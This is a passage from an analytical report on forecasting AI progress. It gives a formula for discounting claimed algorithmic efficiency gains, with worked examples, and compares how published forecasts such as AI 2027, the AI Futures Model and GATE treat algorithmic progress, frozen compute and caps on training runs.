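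The trend also already includes one very large change, the Transformer. Without its 352×, the reconstruction gives about 9.5×, or 1.5× a year from 2017 to 2023, not counting better data. A forecaster who thinks a new architecture might be as important as the Transformer could start from that lower rate, allow separately for data, and add the new architecture with some probability. Adding it to the 2.8× would assume a second such change on top of the one the average already includes.

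## Entering a discounted gain in a compute forecast

A forecast's yearly trend already covers the usual flow of new methods, so a single claim needs its own entry only if it adds something to that trend. The procedure below for sizing that entry is this report's own, not an established method. Most of its inputs are judgements, and careful forecasters could choose quite different values.

### The procedure

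1. Restate the claim as a compute-equivalent gain, G, for the kind of compute that the forecast multiplies, and note the training compute C_M at which the developers measured it. If the published evidence doesn't allow this, enter 1×.
2. Choose p, the probability that the gain transfers and reaches the training runs in question.
3. Choose s, the surviving share on hardware.
4. Choose b, the exponent with which the gain changes with compute. It is zero for a scale-invariant gain and positive for one that grows.
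5. Choose o, the share of the gain that the forecast's yearly trend already includes.
6. Estimate when a large laboratory will adopt the method, and leave the gain out for any threshold that falls before then.

The first five inputs combine as

expected log gain = p · s · (1 − o) · [ln G + b · ln(C_F / C_M)]

C_F is the compute of the frontier run that would use the method. Exponentiating the result gives the expected gain. Dividing the result by ln(r), where r is the yearly growth factor of effective compute, gives the average number of years by which the method brings a threshold forward. The formula averages logarithms because that number of years is proportional to the logarithm of the gain.

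A forecaster who simulates many possible futures should instead give the method its full gain in a share p of them and no gain in the rest. The average shift is the same, but the simulation also shows that no shift is the most likely outcome for most new claims.

The hardware share s belongs in the formula only if the forecaster estimates compute from the number of chips at a fixed utilisation. A forecaster who counts the FLOPs actually performed should set s to 1, because a run that keeps its chips less busy performs fewer FLOPs and the count already reflects the slow hardware.

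### A worked example

Suppose a start-up reports that its architecture cuts training compute by 3× in its own runs of 10^22 FLOPs, and nobody else has tested it. A 20% chance of transfer lies within the range that re-tests of earlier claims suggest. A surviving share of 0.7 is midway between the earlier guesses for decoding and prefill. Assume for now that the gain doesn't change with scale and that the trend includes none of it.

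If the method works, the gain is 3^0.7, or 2.16×. With a 20% chance that it works, the expected log gain is 0.2 × 0.7 × ln(3) = 0.154, which corresponds to 1.17×. If methods improve 3× a year, 2.16× equals about 8 months of algorithmic progress and 1.17× equals under 2 months.

The predicted date of reaching a threshold moves less than this because compute is also growing. If compute grows 5× a year and methods improve 3× a year, effective compute grows 15× a year. At that rate, the 2.16× gain brings the date forward by about 3.4 months, and the 1.17× gain by about three weeks.

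Even these inputs may be too optimistic. The 0.7 accounts only for hardware, and the speedups of new optimisers shrank by half or more on a logarithmic scale when other researchers tuned the baseline. Halving the share to 0.35 would give a gain of 1.47× if the method works and 1.08× in expectation.

If a laboratory that did not invent the method has already used it in a large model, a 90% chance is reasonable, and the expected gain rises to 2.0×. A small gain with good evidence can be worth as much as a large gain without it. Attention residuals, which are used in Kimi K3 and have a net gain of about 1.2×, have an expected gain of about 1.18× at the same 90% chance, slightly more than the untested 3× claim.

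For a gain that grows with scale, a forecaster can take the growth rate from the Ling team's fit for mixture of experts, in which each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 1.26 (b = 0.1). At that rate, a 3× gain at 10^22 FLOPs grows to 7.5× at 10^26. Applying the hardware share reduces this to 4.1× if the method works and 1.33× in expectation. Few methods have shown steady growth over four orders of magnitude, so they might give the growth an even chance of lasting, which lowers the expected gain to 1.24×.

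| Case, before overlap | Chance of working | Gain if it works | Expected gain | Expected progress at 3× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untested 3× claim | 20% | 2.16× | 1.17× | 1.7 months |
| Same claim, already used in a large model | 90% | 2.16× | 2.0× | 7.6 months |
| Untested 3× claim that grows with scale | 20% | 4.1× | 1.33× | 3.1 months |

Overlap changes the order of these cases. If the forecast starts from a model that already uses the method, its effective compute includes the whole gain and the entry should be 1×. If the forecast is about a laboratory that has yet to copy the method, the trend already includes most of the gain as part of the ordinary spread of methods. With an overlap of 80%, the 2.0× gain falls to 1.15×.

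One way to set the overlap for an untested method is to ask which other improvements it would replace. Changes to models and training methods have contributed perhaps 1.24× to 1.6× a year. If the new architecture replaced one ordinary year of such changes, the trend would already include between 28% and 61% of its 2.16× gain. At 50% overlap, the untested claim has an expected gain of 1.08× and moves a threshold date by about ten days.

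Adoption delays matter most for short forecasts. New kinds of attention have taken several years to reach the largest models, so a method announced in late 2026 would probably add nothing to a forecast for 2028. If the threshold is likely to be reached around the time the method is adopted, a forecaster can multiply the expected log gain by the probability that adoption comes first.

### Errors in combining gains

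Averaging ratios instead of their logarithms gives too much weight to large claims. A 20% chance of a 2.16× gain and an 80% chance of no gain average to 1.23×, while averaging the logarithms gives 1.17×. The ordinary average also depends on how the gain is expressed. Averaging the fraction of the original compute needed in each case gives a gain of 1.12×, whereas the logarithmic average is 1.17× either way. The error is much worse for a large claim. With a 5% chance of a 64.5× gain and a 95% chance of no gain, the ordinary average is 4.2× and the logarithmic average is 1.23×.

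Multiplying separate gains overstates their combined effect when the gains overlap. This is easy to miss because a logarithmic average makes each untested claim look modest. Five claims at 1.17× each multiply to 2.16×. In the comparison of LSTMs with modern Transformers, about two-thirds of the combined gain remained on a logarithmic scale, and at that rate the five claims would give 1.67×. Some claims also can't be combined at all. A laboratory can't use two kinds of sparse attention in the same layer, for example, so a forecaster should count only the better of the two.

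If a forecaster counts claimed gains every year on top of a trend that already includes them, the error compounds. Suppose the trend in methods is 3× a year, and the forecaster multiplies it by 2.16× each year for one successful new method. Methods in the forecast then improve by 6.5× a year. After three years, forecast effective compute is ten times too high, and a threshold that should be three years away appears about eight months early.

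It is also an error to apply a saving on long texts directly to pretraining. Forecasters first have to use Amdahl's law to adjust the saving for the share of compute it affects, which leaves a gain close to 1× for texts of a few thousand tokens.

### How published forecasts treat the algorithmic term

None of the main published forecasts has a separate place for a new architecture. They differ in what makes algorithmic efficiency grow.

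Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when AI would outperform the best engineers at an AI company in *Timelines Forecast*, which accompanied AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Part of their method was to list the abilities AI still lacked and estimate how many months each would take at the 2024 rate of progress. They attributed half of that rate to algorithmic progress, which they assumed AI tools would speed up. A new architecture would count as part of the 2024 rate unless the forecaster manually shortened the time estimated for one of the abilities.

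The speedup from intermediate AI systems affected the forecast far more than any plausible architecture would. Because of a coding mistake, Lifland and Jurkovic's program multiplied progress by 3.06 at a halfway point instead of the intended 1.87. They estimate that this moved the median date by about nine months, nearly three times the effect of a successful 2.16× method in the example above.

A month later, Lifland revised the inputs in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* (2025). The evidence suggested efficiency gains of about 4× a year. Lifland raised this by a third on a logarithmic scale, to 6.3×, to allow for methods whose gains grow with compute. Measurements at a fixed level of performance miss some of this growth because they show a method's savings in small runs, not at the frontier. Lifland was highly uncertain about the size of the adjustment.

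Lifland's notes also project that compute growth will fall from 4.5× to 1.55× a year between 2028 and 2031. If the adjustment reflects rising compute, it should shrink as that growth slows. If the extra gain is a power of compute, a factor of 1.59 a year at 4.5× growth becomes about 1.14 at 1.55× growth, and 6.3× becomes 4.6×. The notes include a later slowdown in software progress because companies will hire researchers more slowly, but they don't include this correction.

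The AI Futures Model, which replaced the AI 2027 forecast in December 2025, multiplies training compute by software efficiency. Efficiency improves through research effort, which depends on coding, the choice of experiments and the compute to run them. According to AI Futures Project, the old forecast counted only labour and in effect assumed that improvements would not get harder to find. Adding compute for experiments moved the median date for full automation of coding about one year later. Reducing the effect of early automation, partly by allowing for diminishing returns, moved it about two years later.

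Whitfill and colleagues use a simpler version of the same idea:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

A is the algorithmic multiplier, E is the compute used for experiments, and β and λ are positive constants. A higher β makes further progress harder as A rises. If E stops growing, A still grows, but by a smaller percentage each year.

Epoch AI's model of AI's effects on the economy, *GATE* (2025), uses R&D spending in place of E. Software efficiency starts at 1 in 2025 and initially grows at a rate of 70% a year, which roughly doubles it in the first year. Growth then slows as efficiency rises and approaches a ceiling. The default ceiling is 10,000 times the 2025 level in the parameter table but 100,000 times in the accompanying explanation. *GATE* calls this ceiling highly speculative.

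In models like these, a one-time gain fades. With GATE's default values, constant spending and no ceiling, software efficiency that starts 2.16× higher is 1.47× higher after five years, because each later improvement is harder to find. This fading is reasonable if the new architecture uses up ideas that researchers would have found anyway, but too strong if the architecture opens up a new line of research. Since the fading already represents overlap, a forecaster who enters a gain in such a model should use a small value of o or none.

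| Forecast | What drives algorithmic efficiency | Role of compute for experiments | Role of the size of training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 (April 2025) | the 2024 rate, sped up by AI tools | none | none |
| Lifland's notes (May 2025) | recent rate of 6.3× a year, then slower hiring | none | one fixed adjustment |
| Whitfill and colleagues | experiments | direct | none |
| AI Futures Model | research effort | direct | only through better AI researchers |
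| GATE | R&D spending | part of spending | none |

The last column shows the main weakness for anyone entering a gain that changes with scale. GATE's listed limitations include not capturing how improvements vary with the scale of computation. Ho, writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, knew of no model of self-accelerating software progress that counted larger training runs as a source of efficiency. A forecaster can add this effect by calculating the gain from each year's compute instead of using a single multiplier.

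The weight to put on the algorithmic term also depends on how a forecast uses other evidence. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Lifland's median for full automation of coding from early 2032 to mid 2030, mainly because AI systems had been completing longer coding tasks sooner than expected. None of the reasons it lists concerns a new architecture. A trend in capabilities already includes whatever architectures contributed, so a forecaster who fits one should be especially reluctant to add a separate gain.

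### Growing and frozen compute

Compute may not keep growing at 5× a year. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5× a year. A government might also limit compute, or progress in software might become so fast that compute is effectively constant in comparison.

More compute increases algorithmic gains in two ways. Laboratories can run more and larger experiments, which helps them find new methods, and larger training runs increase the gain from some existing methods. Whitfill et al. and the AI Futures Model include only the first effect. A freeze on all compute would weaken both effects, while a limit on the size of training runs would still let laboratories run more experiments below the limit.

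Forethought calculated that efficiency doubled every 7 months with rising compute and every 13 months with all runs held at 10^18 FLOPs, or about 3.3× and 1.9× a year. The switch to the Transformer accounts for nearly all of the slower rate, so progress at fixed compute after that switch would be much slower than 1.9× a year.

Better data may make up for some of that. The gains Patel and Han measured from better data and better models since 2019 multiply to 44×, or about 1.9× a year. This is almost exactly Forethought's rate at fixed compute, though the sources of progress differ, so 1.9× seems a fair guess for small runs.

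A discounted gain brings a threshold forward by more when compute is frozen, because effective compute then grows more slowly. At 1.9× a year, the 2.16× gain brings the threshold forward by about 14 months instead of 3.4, and the 1.17× expected gain by about three months instead of three weeks. However, a gain that grows with scale stops growing once compute is frozen.

This bears on whether software progress could accelerate by itself. In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems do research that improves AI software, and the improved AI does the next round of research faster, without more chips. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*, also published by Forethought, concludes that this is plausible because AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort going into it has grown, which would make diminishing returns too weak to stop the feedback.

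The usual test for an explosion is r, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each round of progress is faster than the last. Since r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, it depends directly on which estimate of algorithmic progress one uses. If r is 1 at 3× a year, it is 2.1 at 10× a year, Ho's best guess for all training, and about 0.6 at 1.9× a year, the estimate for fixed compute, so the choice of rate alone determines whether the forecast includes an explosion.

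Forethought argues that gains which grow with scale could move a forecast in either direction. Such gains imply that past progress at constant compute was slower than people thought, which is a reason to expect slow progress under a freeze. They also make the past a poorer guide, because larger runs may allow kinds of improvement that nobody could have found before. If compute rose to 10^32 FLOPs before AI took over research, the AI might find many methods that are useless in today's runs of around 10^27. Forethought's analogy is that organising 10,000 people well probably achieves more than organising ten well, so larger systems may leave more room for improvement. I find the argument for slower progress stronger, because measurements support it, at least at small scale, while the case for new kinds of improvement depends mostly on analogy.

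Most of these measurements cover pretraining loss. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, and nobody has published how gains there vary with compute. Forethought thinks these gains probably also grow with scale, because a model must sometimes succeed at a task before training can reinforce success. If that guess is wrong, progress in reinforcement learning could continue even if compute were frozen.

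Josephson (2025), who helped run the tests of small GPT-2-style models described earlier, uses them to make a related case in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. Josephson estimates that methods that need large amounts of compute account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain, but seems to reach that figure by comparing ratios. On a logarithmic scale, a 50× gain from the Transformer, the top of the range given, would account for 76% of a total that also included 3.5× from the other methods.

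Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though few laboratories can afford frontier-scale runs. Josephson replies that a small experiment at a leading laboratory may use hundreds of H100 chips, far more than most researchers had a few years ago. DeepSeek-V3 fits both views. DeepSeek trained it in 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million for the largest Llama 3.1 model, but the methods that helped most, such as mixture of experts, work best at scale.

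Ho now thinks a software intelligence explosion is less likely than before, because it may be hard to improve software quickly without larger training runs. Ho still gives about a 15% chance that software efficiency could rise by five orders of magnitude in a year. Better training data and reinforcement learning environments might reduce the need for larger runs. Coordination may be another limit. Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report, listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, that progress might depend on how well millions of AI researchers can divide up their work and combine the results.

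### Limits on training runs

Some proposals for slowing AI would cap the compute of any one training run, but better methods let a developer do more under the cap. Forethought cites a proposed international agreement that would set the cap at 10^24 FLOPs. Its drafters note that the compute needed for a given capability falls 3× a year, so they also want to restrict algorithmic research, which they admit would be controversial.

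If efficiency improves 3× a year, a run of 10^24 FLOPs would match today's 10^26 after 4.2 years, compared with 7.2 years at 1.9×. If much of past progress came from larger runs, a compute cap would stay effective longer than its supporters fear, and restrictions on research would be less necessary. The calculation leaves out distillation from models trained before the cap and gains from reinforcement learning, both of which could shorten the time.

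A cap also lowers the value of a claimed gain that grows with scale. After the hardware discount, the method in the worked example, which has a 3× gain at 10^22 FLOPs, would be worth 4.1× in a run of 10^26 FLOPs but 3.0× in a run of 10^24.

The reverse policy lets compute grow while governments try to slow algorithmic progress. Forethought describes one such proposal, AI 2040, in which training runs grow from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOPs by 2035. Forethought considers its findings moderate evidence that this approach would fail, because large runs make a method with a growing gain hard to miss. If nobody had discovered the Transformer, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM by perhaps 100× instead of 1,000×, so noticing it would take little skill. A forecaster of such a scenario should therefore assume short delays before adoption and keep the growth exponent b above zero for methods with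 good evidence of a growing gain.

### When to revise a discount

An independent re-test is the most useful new evidence for an untested claim. Suppose a real gain would pass such a test 80% of the time and a false one 10% of the time. A pass raises the probability of transfer from 20% to 67% and the expected gain in the worked example from 1.17× to 1.67×. A failure lowers them to 5% and 1.04×. The 80% and 10% are guesses, and a test with a shared recipe deserves less weight than this calculation gives it, as the Tencent result for attention residuals showed.

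A year without adoption is weaker evidence against a method that usually takes longer to adopt. If a new kind of attention that works takes five years on average to reach a large model, one year without adoption should lower a 20% probability that it works only to about 17%. For a small change that takes a year on average, the same wait should lower it to about 8%. The evidence against a method is stronger if its developers leave it out of their own next model, as MiniMax did with linear attention in M2. A redesigned version may still succeed, but the forecaster should treat it as a new claim with its own measurements.

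Other evidence should change only one input:

- A published timing of a complete training step should replace the guess for s. So should a new chip, if its balance of arithmetic and memory bandwidth differs much from the old one's.
- A third or fourth model size, with the baseline retuned each time, should change b. If the gain was growing and then levels off, b should go to zero from that point on.
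- A better baseline should reduce G itself. FlashAttention did this to most approximate attention methods within a year.
- Once a new estimate of the yearly trend includes models that use the method, o should go to 1 and the separate entry should disappear.

If compute grows more slowly, a forecaster should recheck every gain entered in the forecast, because each one then moves the predicted dates further. New evidence about total progress should change the yearly rate of progress but not the discount on any one method.
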